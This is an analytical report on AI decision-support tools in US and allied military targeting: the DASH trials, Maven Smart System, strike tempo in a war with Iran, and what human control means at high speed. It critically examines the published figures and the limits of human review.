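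In September 2024, the Air Force and industry held an early two-way test of software that generates courses of action. In 2025, the Air Force began a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each event lasts about two weeks. Developers work alongside battle managers, write or adapt software on the spot, and then watch crews use it in a simulated fight. The Air Force keeps the events unclassified so that more companies and allies can take part.

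### April 2025: deciding what to do about an object

Four companies and a military coding team took part in the first trial, in Las Vegas, along with American and Canadian battle managers. The teams' software had to recommend actions within limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available. The choices included rescue and resupply as well as attack. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that the crews first went through a combat scenario with only their usual tools and training, then faced a similar but not identical one with the new software.

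The Air Force reported that the software cut average decision time by a factor of seven. It responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". These results are impressive for software coded in about a week, but the Air Force called them an initial analysis and did not give the times in seconds or the number of crews.

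Every crew also worked without the software first and with it second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster. The second scenario may also have been easier. Researchers normally control for both problems by having half the crews use the software first and swapping the scenarios between groups.

"On par" could also mean either the same number of errors or the same error rate, and the Air Force's article does not make clear which. The first would be a much better result. If a crew alone gives ten answers and two are wrong, software that gives 30 answers would get two wrong in the first case and six in the second.

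### Summer 2025: choosing the means of attack

In July 2025, six companies and the military coding team wrote software for the second trial, which covered matching weapons and other means to targets. When a new task appeared on the battle manager's screen, the software ranked the options for carrying it out, often with reasons. The companies tested their programs in 45-minute simulations. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, which draws on a visit to the trial, reports that the options included Army anti-missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Several battle managers found these options difficult because they had trained on aircraft. One said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment.

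The published results don't agree. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who took part, gave his figures to The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The official summary is the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

| Figures from | Time | Number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in The War Zone | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | 10, against 3 for people |
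| Ohlund, in DefenseScoop | 16 times faster | 30 times more |
| U.S. Department of War | Under 10 seconds | 30 times more |
| A battle manager, in DefenseScoop | About 10 minutes without the software | None given |

Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, not 16 times faster. Both figures could be right if the general timed only the software and the colonel timed crews using it. For example, a crew that took one minute to read the list and choose would be 16 times faster than one that took 16 minutes. Somebody may also have turned "16 minutes" into "sixteen-fold" by mistake.

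Ten options is a little over three times as many as three, not 30 times as many. Ohlund adds that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The figures may differ because Claude counted the options that crews saw and Ohlund counted everything the programs produced. All these accounts support the view that the software was much faster and produced more options, but none gives a reliable exact measure of the difference.

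Generating more options helps only if the crew has time to consider them. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each of 300 options would need 25 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes the crews needed without software. In practice the crew looks at the top of the list, so how the software ranks the options matters far more than how many it generates.

According to the official account, the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. The fault was easy to fix, but it caused at least two thirds of that company's bad recommendations. If three options were each 70 percent likely to be valid and failed independently, at least one would be valid 97 percent of the time. When one fault affects all three, they can all fail together, so a long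 list of options gives much less protection than it seems to.

Claude described one kind of mistake, in which the software would pair a weapon that uses an infrared sensor with a target under cloud because it had not taken the weather into account. This sounds more like a missing limit than a hallucination, the term The War Zone's headline uses for the errors. An optimiser without weather data would make the same mistake, as the example of the launcher and the radar showed, and a language model could omit the cloud without inventing anything. Claude said two weeks was too little time to build in checks, and he expected to need a person to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

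Some of the problems came from the Air Force's own data. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, which suggested to him that the service should organise its data better. One company team said the software would have been better if the Air Force had released the data files when it first invited proposals.

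### September 2025: drafting whole plans

Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part in the third trial, again with six companies and a military team. This time the task was to generate complete courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

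People typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 percent for the best software. According to Ohlund, the tools produced plans that covered risk, fuel, timing, force packages and routes "in under one minute".

In the same article, Henley quotes him as saying the machines were "up to 90% faster". A 90 percent cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes, so a plan in under a minute would mean a cut of about 95 percent or more. Both claims can be true if they rest on different measurements, such as the software's running time and the time a crew needed to finish a plan with it. The public accounts don't explain the difference. By either figure, the software drafted plans much faster than people did.

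The quality comparison needs more care, and Ohlund himself gave Breaking Defense most of the reasons. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and put the crews under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews normally use classified networks with real performance data, but here they had unclassified approximations.

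People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. Modest differences in handling details can produce a large gap in the quality of finished plans. If every plan had ten parts that all had to be right, a crew that got each part right 93 percent of the time would produce a good plan only 48 percent of the time. To reach 97 percent, software would need to get each part right 99.7 percent of the time. The real plans were surely less uniform. Giving the crews a good search tool for the briefing might have narrowed the gap.

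The winning software also had help that the crews did not. Before timing began, its developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages into something their program could use. This was legitimate engineering, but it means the 97 percent figure measures only how well the software planned from clean input. A headquarters at war may receive much of its information in unexpected formats.

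The Air Force has published the percentage for only the best tool and compared it with typical human performance. This favours the software even if all the tools are equally good. If seven tools each produce viable plans 85 percent of the time, and evaluators score 30 plans from each, luck alone will raise the best tool's score to about 93 percent on average. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but an air force that bought the winner should expect somewhat less than 97 percent, and a buyer can learn little about the other tools from that figure. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew.

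First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager who began the trial as a sceptic, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She may have used a weaker tool, or the plans may have been viable but unfinished. Either way, her description suggests that crews still had to work on the plans the software produced.

The simulation again did not model weather. Organisers instead told crews about its effects, for example that an airfield had closed, so the trial offers little evidence that developers had fixed the problem of infrared weapons and cloud. Ohlund also said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations". The organisers were watching for them, and the tools worked from a fixed set of checked documents, which reduces the risk. But his statement does not establish how often the tools hallucinated, because it does not include the number of outputs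 that people examined or what they counted as a hallucination.

The crews' lack of training was arguably a realistic condition. Battle managers would face these unfamiliar combinations of ships, satellites and aircraft in a war with a major power, and Ohlund chose the problems for that reason. The trial supports the claim that software can help people plan with unfamiliar equipment when the data are already in order, but it doesn't show that software plans better than an experienced crew on a familiar task. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

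### 2026: joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial called MASH, where the M stands for "Multi". It linked all three functions, so that one company's program recommended an action, another's matched means to that action, and a third's drafted the plan. Six companies and the military team took part, and members of the US Space Force joined the crews for the first time. The Air Force Research Laboratory built an orchestrator, a program that passes data between the tools in a form each can use. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the crews saw the same display whichever company's software was running.

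Linking tools also allows errors in one to carry into the next. If each of three tools gives a valid output 90 percent of the time when its input is right, and nobody corrects errors between steps, the full sequence will be valid only about 73 percent of the time. The linked system's error rate is therefore the most useful result the trial could produce, but the public accounts don't include it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was continuing and that early trends mirrored the previous gains in speed.

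Captain Adam Sochia said a single task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that the software let them complete five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. The team's extra week of practice may explain some of the gain, and one captain's impression is weak evidence, though he did the work himself. Ten minutes is far longer than the seconds that planning software needed in earlier trials. If the programs in May were similarly quick, people probably spent most of the ten minutes reading, choosing and correcting.

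The next DASH event took place in July. FedOps (2026), a website that republishes US government contract notices, gives the planned dates as 13 to 23 July. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* includes a photograph of a briefing on the 23rd. The caption describes the task as recommending actions against targets and quickly generating courses of action. A member of the Space Force led the crew. Organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulated fight, which is a good test of whether a tool recalculates its plan or continues with one that has become illegal.

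The government owns the orchestrator, so the Air Force can replace one company's tool without rebuilding the rest, and evaluators could give competing tools identical input and compare them directly. In July, laboratory software measured each run with and without the companies' tools and showed the results to crews and developers at once. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account, quotes officials who say that the data confirmed the benefits for operators, but it gives no times, error rates or numbers of plans.

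The Air Force evidently has better evidence than it has released. No public technical paper from its research laboratory appears to report how many crews took part in the trials, how evaluators scored a plan or how every tool performed. Almost everything known about the results comes from press releases and officers who run or support the programme. The officers have been fairly open about the weaknesses in interviews, which makes their account more credible, but outsiders can't check the numbers. Results from elsewhere don't make up for this, because the Brazilian test was about finding facts in a manual and the NATO group's review of reinforcement learning included no field tests.

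### Planning the next day's flying

The DASH tools are meant for battle managers with minutes to act. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that software could help as much with the air tasking order, the daily schedule that takes about three days to prepare. They write that public discussion of such software has relied mostly on vague notions of its military use, and they offer the air tasking order as a detailed case. One of them saw the delay frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when he wanted to strike a couple of dozen known targets earlier than planned and had to wait three or four days. Aircraft on alert can strike a few unexpected targets, but not dozens.

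Staff fix the target list 36 hours before the day of flying. After that, each new target takes aircraft from another mission, which then has to change too, and staff rarely have time to work out all the changes. Delivery companies such as FedEx and Amazon use software that constantly reschedules trucks and parcels, and the CSET paper proposes the same kind of calculation for aircraft and weapons. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that staff could allocate aircraft in a few hours, including review, instead of the 12 to 18 hours implied by an older Air Force study. Writing out the order, with its call signs, frequencies and refuelling times, would take little more than the time to check it.

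Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give language models a small role in planning and reject a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM" that does everything. A model could draft the written instructions that accompany the order, or remove details that an allied country may not see. Conventional algorithms would do the scheduling, and experienced people would still choose the weapon for each target and plan the tactics. This division seems right, because software can check a schedule against firm limits, while deciding how to approach a defended target depends on factors that nobody has recorded as data.

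The comparison with parcel delivery is limited because enemies shoot at aircraft, and targets may move when aircraft get close. A schedule that uses every tanker fully would be efficient but fragile in a war, where planners need spare fuel in case a base closes. Engineers can add reserves and enemy defences to the calculation, but these are uncertain. The system is also only a proposal, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco infer its benefits from commercial software and the Army's experience with Maven, not from a trial with an air operations centre.

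They expect data to be a bigger obstacle than software. The program would need to know which aircraft are fit to fly, which pilots hold which qualifications, and how many weapons and how much fuel each base has. Individual units keep much of this information in spreadsheets, slides and notebooks, and their staff may not want to share it. In the September trial, the winning company had to organize about 20 pages of material before its software could plan well. For the air tasking order, the Air Force would have to do the same for every squadron, and keep doing it as aircraft broke down and weapons ran out.

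## Shortening the chain: how much time is saved and what it is worth

A planning tool that works in seconds speeds up only one part of the sensor-to-shooter chain. Its value to an air force depends on how long the other steps take, and on whether the aim is to hit a particular target sooner (lower latency) or to hit more targets in a day (higher throughput). Throughput can be high even when each target takes a long time to pass through the chain, because many targets can be in the chain at once.

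### One fast step in a slow chain

In the Air Force's second planning trial, people needed about 16 minutes to draw up options and the software about 8 seconds. Suppose that step belongs to a chain that takes an hour, with invented times for the other steps:

| Step | Without the software | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the launcher | 12 min | 12 min |
| Draw up the options | 16 min | 8 s |
| Check the target record and the law | 10 min | 10 min |
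| Get a commander's approval | 7 min | 7 min |
| Fly there and release the weapon | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 60 min | 44 min 8 s |

The software does its own step 120 times faster, but the strike comes only 26 percent sooner, after about 44 minutes. Even if software did all the staff work instantly, the aircraft would still need 15 minutes to reach the target.

Throughput depends on the slowest step. Suppose one team works on each step and there are enough aircraft for the flights to overlap. Planners who need 16 minutes per target can handle 3.75 an hour, so the chain can't handle more than that. With the software, identifying launchers becomes the slowest step, at five an hour, and throughput rises by a third. A second team of planners would have produced the same increase, but no single strike would have happened sooner.

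Speeding up an early step can make some targets wait longer. If image software flags 20 launchers an hour for a lawyer who can check only six, the queue grows by 14 an hour. After three hours, 42 targets are waiting, and the next one will wait seven hours unless somebody moves it up the queue.

Confusing the two measures also makes the same result look different across reports. Breaking Defense (2025) put the software's advantage in the trial at about 400 times instead of 120. The 400 figure compares the average time per plan, 0.8 seconds against 320, so it measures throughput, while the 120 figure measures latency.

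### How Maven Smart System joins the steps

Much of the delay in a real chain comes between the steps, when staff move information from one computer system to another. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted by CSIS, said that targeting used to take "about eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right". Some analysts worked from printouts made at terminals in different places. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Stanley more recently put the number of systems replaced by Maven Smart System at "six, eight, ten".

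With Maven, staff hunting a missile launcher start from a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson compared it to a Google Earth for war, with white dots that give each object's coordinates and elevation and show whether it is friendly or hostile. The map also puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst confirms or corrects the launcher's label, and a program called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes aircraft and munitions.

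*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the same software then sends the request up the chain of command for approval and on to the unit that will fire. After the strike, staff watch the result through the sensor feeds and store the damage assessment in the system. Each user sees only what their role and security clearance allow, so allied officers can work on the same platform.

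A shared record also spreads mistakes faster. If someone enters the launcher's position wrongly, the analyst, the planner and the lawyer all see the same wrong position at once. Retyping it into several systems also caused errors, but it gave several people a reason to look at the coordinates.

### What language models add

Image models can produce thousands of detections, more than an analyst can remember. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can find patterns in those detections over time. An analyst might ask in plain English which depots launchers have visited most often this month, instead of searching the database by hand. According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, Maven can also search libraries of intelligence reports and lets users who can't program build small applications and semi-automatic assistants for routine tasks.

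Before American staff can give an intelligence report to an ally, they have to check the rules on foreign disclosure, which CSIS calls a notoriously slow process. Maven includes a library of those rules that a language model can search, and a single place to process disclosure requests. In a coalition war, this could save more time than faster image recognition, because an ally can't strike a launcher until it has been told about it.

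An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for satellite imagery and maps, told Manson that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold. Over the whole chain, that would cut an hour to 72 seconds, less time than most aircraft need to reach a target. But CSIS's account of the claim does not make clear which tasks became faster, or whether "speed" means the time per target or the number of targets processed in a given time.

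These functions have relied on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which is now in dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use the model. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an add-on, since Maven could combine data and assess damage before it had any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the article adds that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps the other parts of the system work together. Staff used language models heavily during the war with Iran. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use rose by 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that the models process. These figures measure how much text the models handled, not how useful it was.

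### From experiment to program of record

In a memo on 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the defence budget. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, says the change should bring stable, long-term funding and make it easier for all the services to adopt the system. The memo also moved oversight from the imagery agency to the Pentagon's AI office and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts with Palantir.

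Feinberg set a deadline of 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Eight days before that date, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the move as an order and did not report its completion. Funding is growing regardless. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025, and has requested $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related battle management platform.

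James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Manson had counted just over 25,000 accounts at the end of March, so the two were probably counting different things. Rapid adoption is good evidence that commands want the software, but it can't show how much time the software saves them. The public evidence on time saved comes mainly from one series of exercises and one war.

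### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a force that deploys at short notice, developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of War, these began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise and now take place three times a year. Staff practise the whole chain, starting each round with simple simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. Developers work in 90-day cycles tied to the exercises. In one case, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it.

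Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that is right, each person did the work of about a hundred. That saving in labour would matter most to armed forces with few trained targeting staff. But the 20 could have matched the earlier cell's daily total without handling any single target faster.

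The comparison is also hard to check. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. She says that details of the system's use are not appropriate to publish, and she gives the comparison without the number of targets, time per target or error rate. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the 20 people worked in exercises designed by their own side. Those 20 also depended on people outside their cell, including developers from at least 21 companies. The exercises make a large saving in staff plausible, but the ratio of 100 to 1 is too uncertain to use in planning a headquarters.

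C4ISRNET, a defence news site, reported in 2024 that the corps could complete a "target pass" in under a minute. The term seems to mean handing a target from one part of the chain to the next, so the figure probably covers a single step, like the 8 seconds in the planning trial.

The figure of 1,000 an hour also comes from Scarlet Dragon, where it began as a goal. Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. By March 2026, the figure was being applied to Maven's output. Tom's Hardware, relying on a report in The Register, reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the imagery agency's director, said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army's goal was harder than generating recommendations because it required people to judge them, and no public test shows that any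 unit has reached it.

### The strike figures from Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in 38 days. Stanley, whose office runs Maven, gave the 13,000 figure and credits the system with helping to reach it. Neither figure measures how long it took to decide on a strike.

Staff had prepared most of the opening-day targets beforehand. Tollast and colleagues write that strikes on this scale were possible only because staff had combined decades of data from many sources. Defense One, again following Joshi, explains that intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, which planners then turn into a war plan. If analysts entered a bunker in the database in 2016 and a missile hit it on the first morning of the war, the latency from entry to strike was ten years.

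The number of targets struck in a day therefore depends heavily on how many aircraft and missiles were ready and how long the prepared target list was. After the first day, US forces struck an average of about 324 targets a day, less than a third of the opening rate, which fits this explanation. They may have used up the prepared list, though tired crews and a need to save weapons would also have slowed the pace.

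CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This is hard to reconcile with Tollast and colleagues' description of the campaign's tempo as one not seen since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If American forces could strike at a similar pace in 2003 with thousands of staff, Maven's main contribution may have been to reduce the number of staff needed. Manson, who has studied the project for years, said the first day's thousand targets were "not exclusively down to AI".

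Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By that account, the labour per target fell by a factor of 1,300 to 2,600. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about five minutes for each of 2,000 targets, which is enough to review a file that others have prepared but not to build one. Sankar, whose company sells the software, gave no details of what the work included.

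Few public figures measure latency itself. Manson describes American staff telling the Ukrainians about a suspected mobile missile launcher, which the Ukrainians hit 18 minutes later. Unlike the Iran figures, this measurement follows one moving target through part of the chain. But it is a single success that someone chose to tell a journalist about, and the 18 minutes exclude everything that happened before the Americans passed on the tip. Outsiders could judge what Maven contributed in Iran only if the Pentagon published the times for all dynamic targets, including those that escaped. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the war.

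### How long a reviewer has

Higher throughput reduces the time available to check each target unless an air force adds reviewers. The calculation is simple:

review time per target = number of reviewers × length of the period ÷ number of targets

Ten reviewers on duty around the clock have 14,400 minutes a day between them, which gives each target 14.4 minutes if there are 1,000 targets a day. At 1,000 targets an hour, they have 600 minutes to divide, or 36 seconds per target. The table also includes the average pace in Iran and the 3,000 targets a day that one European general wants to identify, according to Tollast and colleagues.

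| Pace | Time per target with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed on duty for 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (the average in Iran) | 42 minutes | 4 |
| 1,000 a day | 14.4 minutes | 11 |
| 3,000 a day | 4.8 minutes | 32 |
| 1,000 an hour | 36 seconds | 250 |

The number of reviewers is invented, since the Pentagon has not said how many people checked targets during the war. The calculation also assumes that reviewers take no breaks, do no other work and check each target once. If two people have to agree on every strike, the times halve. Keeping 250 people on duty in three shifts a day would take 750 trained staff, not counting cover for leave. Needing that many staff would cancel much of the saving from Scarlet Dragon.

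Staff can relieve the pressure by reviewing fixed targets months before a war, so that on the day they need only confirm that nothing has changed. A rate of 1,000 strikes a day therefore does not prove that anyone rushed the reviews. Not every recommendation becomes a strike, but rejecting the bad ones also takes attention. If the software recommends 1,000 targets and reviewers look only at the 100 it ranks highest, the software has in practice rejected the other 900.

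### The argument for speed

Supporters of faster targeting rely on four premises, though they seldom set them out together:

1. Important targets move away or fire before a slow force can strike them.
2. The faster side acts on fresher information.
3. Software saves time without any loss of judgement.
4. More strikes bring the war's aims closer.

Hart (2025), a retired Royal Air Force intelligence officer who now advises the software company Oracle, makes perhaps the fullest case in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*. He recalls that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day against a weak state, Libya, in 2011, and blames the targeting organisation as well as a shortage of aircraft. He argues that a war with a major power would require hundreds a day, and wants at least a tenfold increase in capacity without more staff. The gap he describes is real, although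 Oracle sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends.

**Targets that move or fire first.** The first premise is true for a mobile launcher or an artillery battery, because by the time a late strike arrives, the target has left and may already have fired. A small time saving can matter a great deal. Suppose sensors detect launchers as soon as they are exposed, and exposure times are spread evenly between 15 and 75 minutes. Shortening the chain from 60 minutes to 44 would then raise the share of launchers reached in time from 25 percent to about 52 percent. But if no launcher stayed exposed for more than 40 minutes, the same saving would make no difference, because both chains would miss them all.

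Bridges, runways and factories don't move, so a faster decision usually gains little against them. For targets where speed does matter, such as launchers, letting a more junior officer approve strikes could save more time than any planning tool if a commander's approval takes 30 minutes. Hart accepts this and calls for commanders to delegate such authority in advance. He goes further for some tactical targets, which he thinks forces must engage faster than people can decide.

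Information about a moving target loses value quickly. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it was last seen after an hour, but only within about 29 kilometres after 44 minutes, which cuts the area to search by almost half. A force that acts sooner therefore needs fewer sensors to find the target again.

However, a shorter chain reduces only the delay after information enters it. If a satellite picture is three hours old when it reaches the analyst, even a decision made in ten seconds relies on three-hour-old information. The record behind the strike on the school in Minab was years out of date. Waiting can also improve the evidence. In the earlier example of the launcher and the radio receiver, a second sensor raised the probability of a correct identification from 18 to 82 percent. If the receiver needs ten minutes, a force that doesn't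 wait will act on newer but much less reliable information.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because it lets people check the labels quickly. The best argument for this is that analysts used to spend nearly all their time gathering data, and doing less of that work, such as copying coordinates, does not weaken their judgement. Stanley adds that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes.

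Whether judgement suffers depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose an officer spends 20 minutes on a target, 15 collecting data and five judging it, and software cuts the collecting to one minute. If the number of targets stays the same, the officer can spend up to 19 minutes judging each one. Alternatively, the officer can handle just over three times as many targets and still spend five minutes judging each. But if the commander demands ten times as many, the officer has only one minute to judge each target. CSIS infers its conclusion from how the software works and does not cite a measurement of decision quality, so it supports the claim that planners can work faster without judging worse, but not that they do so in practice.

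British planners have tried to avoid a conflict between speed and checks. Slides for the Digital Targeting Web, the UK's project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, include the principle that assurance, legal checks, ethics and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that checks can no more speed up a targeting cycle than friction can speed up a moving object. They are right about any single target, which will always get through sooner without a check. Across the whole chain, however, checks can save time, because a lawyer who rejects a target early saves others the work of planning a strike on it. This is a reason to check early, but it doesn't justify making a check shorter than the evidence requires.

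**More strikes and the aims of the war.** In Hart's best case, an enemy's forces are a system whose parts depend on one another. If an air force hits its radars, headquarters and fuel depots within a few hours, the enemy can't repair one part before losing the next, as it could if the strikes were spread over a month. Hart also thinks that a visible ability to do this would help deter an attack. This is a good argument for high throughput at the start of a major war, provided staff have chosen targets whose loss will disrupt the others.

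The value of each extra strike tends to fall because staff normally put the best targets first. To keep up a high daily number of strikes, a force can start accepting lesser targets or weaker evidence, and lowering the minimum score on an image detector will add many targets of both kinds. Defense One reports Joshi's view that the Iran campaign had "operational excellence" but lacked a causal mechanism linking the targets to the aims of the war. Tollast and colleagues judge that neither the Iran war nor Israel's war in Gaza could yet be called a strategic victory, despite the historic speed and scale of the targeting. The two wars show that a very large number of strikes is not enough to win, but they can't prove that fast targeting fails, since both might have gone worse without it.

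Weapons also run out. At the average pace in Iran, US forces would strike about 61,600 targets in 180 days, and many targets need more than one weapon. Stanley himself asked in September whether American supply chains could sustain such a conflict for months or years, and said the military was not good at understanding that problem. If missiles are the bottleneck, a faster targeting system only uses up the stock sooner, though it can still help a commander choose the best use for each missile.

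Escalation is the hardest risk to measure. An enemy that loses a missile launcher may see the loss as an ordinary part of the battle or as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Hart wants tight control over strikes on some strategic targets so that they don't cross a nuclear threshold. He proposes a "command rheostat" with which leaders would allow more or less automation depending on the target and the situation. This is sensible if staff can tell nuclear targets from conventional ones. Where the same launcher can carry either kind of missile, the most urgent target may also be the one leaders need the most time to decide on.

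The case for speed is therefore strong for mobile weapons about to fire, as long as they are reliably identified and the attacker has a weapon within reach. It is much weaker for fixed targets.

### Why European forces have a harder problem

The United States fought Iran under a single national command, with a common software platform and a target database built over many years. European forces would face different conditions in a war with Russia. The test case for Tollast and colleagues is the British Army's ambition for one brigade to defeat a Russian combined arms army, a much larger formation. Russia's 6th Combined Arms Army alone has 170 drone crews, and an army of this kind at full strength could have another 40 to 45 headquarters far behind the front. Air defences, guns and supply units could bring the number of possible targets into the thousands, many of them moving.

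Finding possible targets would be easier than confirming them. Direction-finding equipment can pick up dozens of radio sources at once, but it becomes less accurate at long range, and the enemy can transmit false signals. Unless a target is somewhere remote, staff will usually want a picture from a drone, aircraft or satellite before they strike. Every headquarters will want the same few sensors, so requests for them will queue. Tollast and colleagues cite some evidence from Ukraine that hunting drone crews can draw sensors away from more important work, such as finding supply depots. Software that assigns sensors automatically could shorten the queue, but decoys could also cause it to send sensors to false targets.

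European governments would have to give up some control over individual strikes. During two decades of counter-terrorism, ministers and senior officials became used to being closely involved in sensitive operations. If a force planned 300 strikes a day and a minister spent ten minutes on one in every ten, those decisions would take five hours a day. Tollast and colleagues conclude that mid-level and even junior commanders will have to approve most strikes, and that some of their decisions will harm civilians or provoke escalation. Ministers would still answer for the results. A British defence official told them that the public sees the damage on social media at once and demands an explanation, which makes ministers less willing to delegate just when they need to.

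The paper advises ministers to accept more delegation and risk, or at least to set more precise limits in advance, as the UK Defence Journal also stresses. Precise limits seem the better option. For example, a brigade could be allowed to strike a launcher in open country but required to ask about one within 500 metres of housing. This would save the minister's time and keep political control over the cases that matter most. The rule works only if the map correctly shows where people live.

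Hart and the RUSI researchers agree that communications will often fail in such a war. Hart wants ships, aircraft and ground units to carry enough computing power to find and strike targets when they are cut off from headquarters. Tollast and colleagues at RUSI ask how scattered units that may be keeping radio silence can then follow a common plan. Units with long-range weapons could each make sensible local choices but together wear the enemy down without attacking what mattered most, and two allies could fire scarce missiles at the same bridge.

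Shared software would reduce some of these problems, and NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. But allies also need to share their targeting restrictions. If one country's staff have recorded that striking a building would endanger civilians, and the warning doesn't reach another country's system, that system may present the building as a lawful target. Mobile phone masts are harder to handle, because Russian drone crews, friendly troops and civilians may all depend on the same one. Software can send the mast's position to every ally in seconds, but the allies would have to agree beforehand on who may order its destruction.

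## What counts as a human decision

Governments that buy targeting software usually promise that people will stay in control of the use of force. At 1,000 targets an hour, ten reviewers would have 36 seconds for each one, and approval that quick may not amount to control. Officials, lawyers and campaigners use several set phrases for the human role, and most require less than they seem to.

### In the loop, on the loop and by exception

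A person is "in the loop" if a strike cannot go ahead until that person approves it. A person is "on the loop" if the software goes ahead by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Under control "by exception", the software goes ahead with routine cases and refers only unusual ones to a person.

The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose software has recommended a strike on a missile launcher, and the officer on duty is busy on the telephone:

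| Arrangement | The officer's job | If the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or reject every strike | No strike takes place |
| On the loop | Watch, and stop a strike if necessary | The strike goes ahead |
| By exception | Approve or reject the cases the software refers | Referred strikes wait and all others go ahead |

Phrases such as "in the loop" describe where a person sits in the process but not how well that person understands the target. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was in the loop, since its operators decided to fire. The phrases are also unclear unless someone specifies which action the person controls. An officer may have to approve every weapon release while software finds and ranks the targets and matches them to weapons without anyone's approval.

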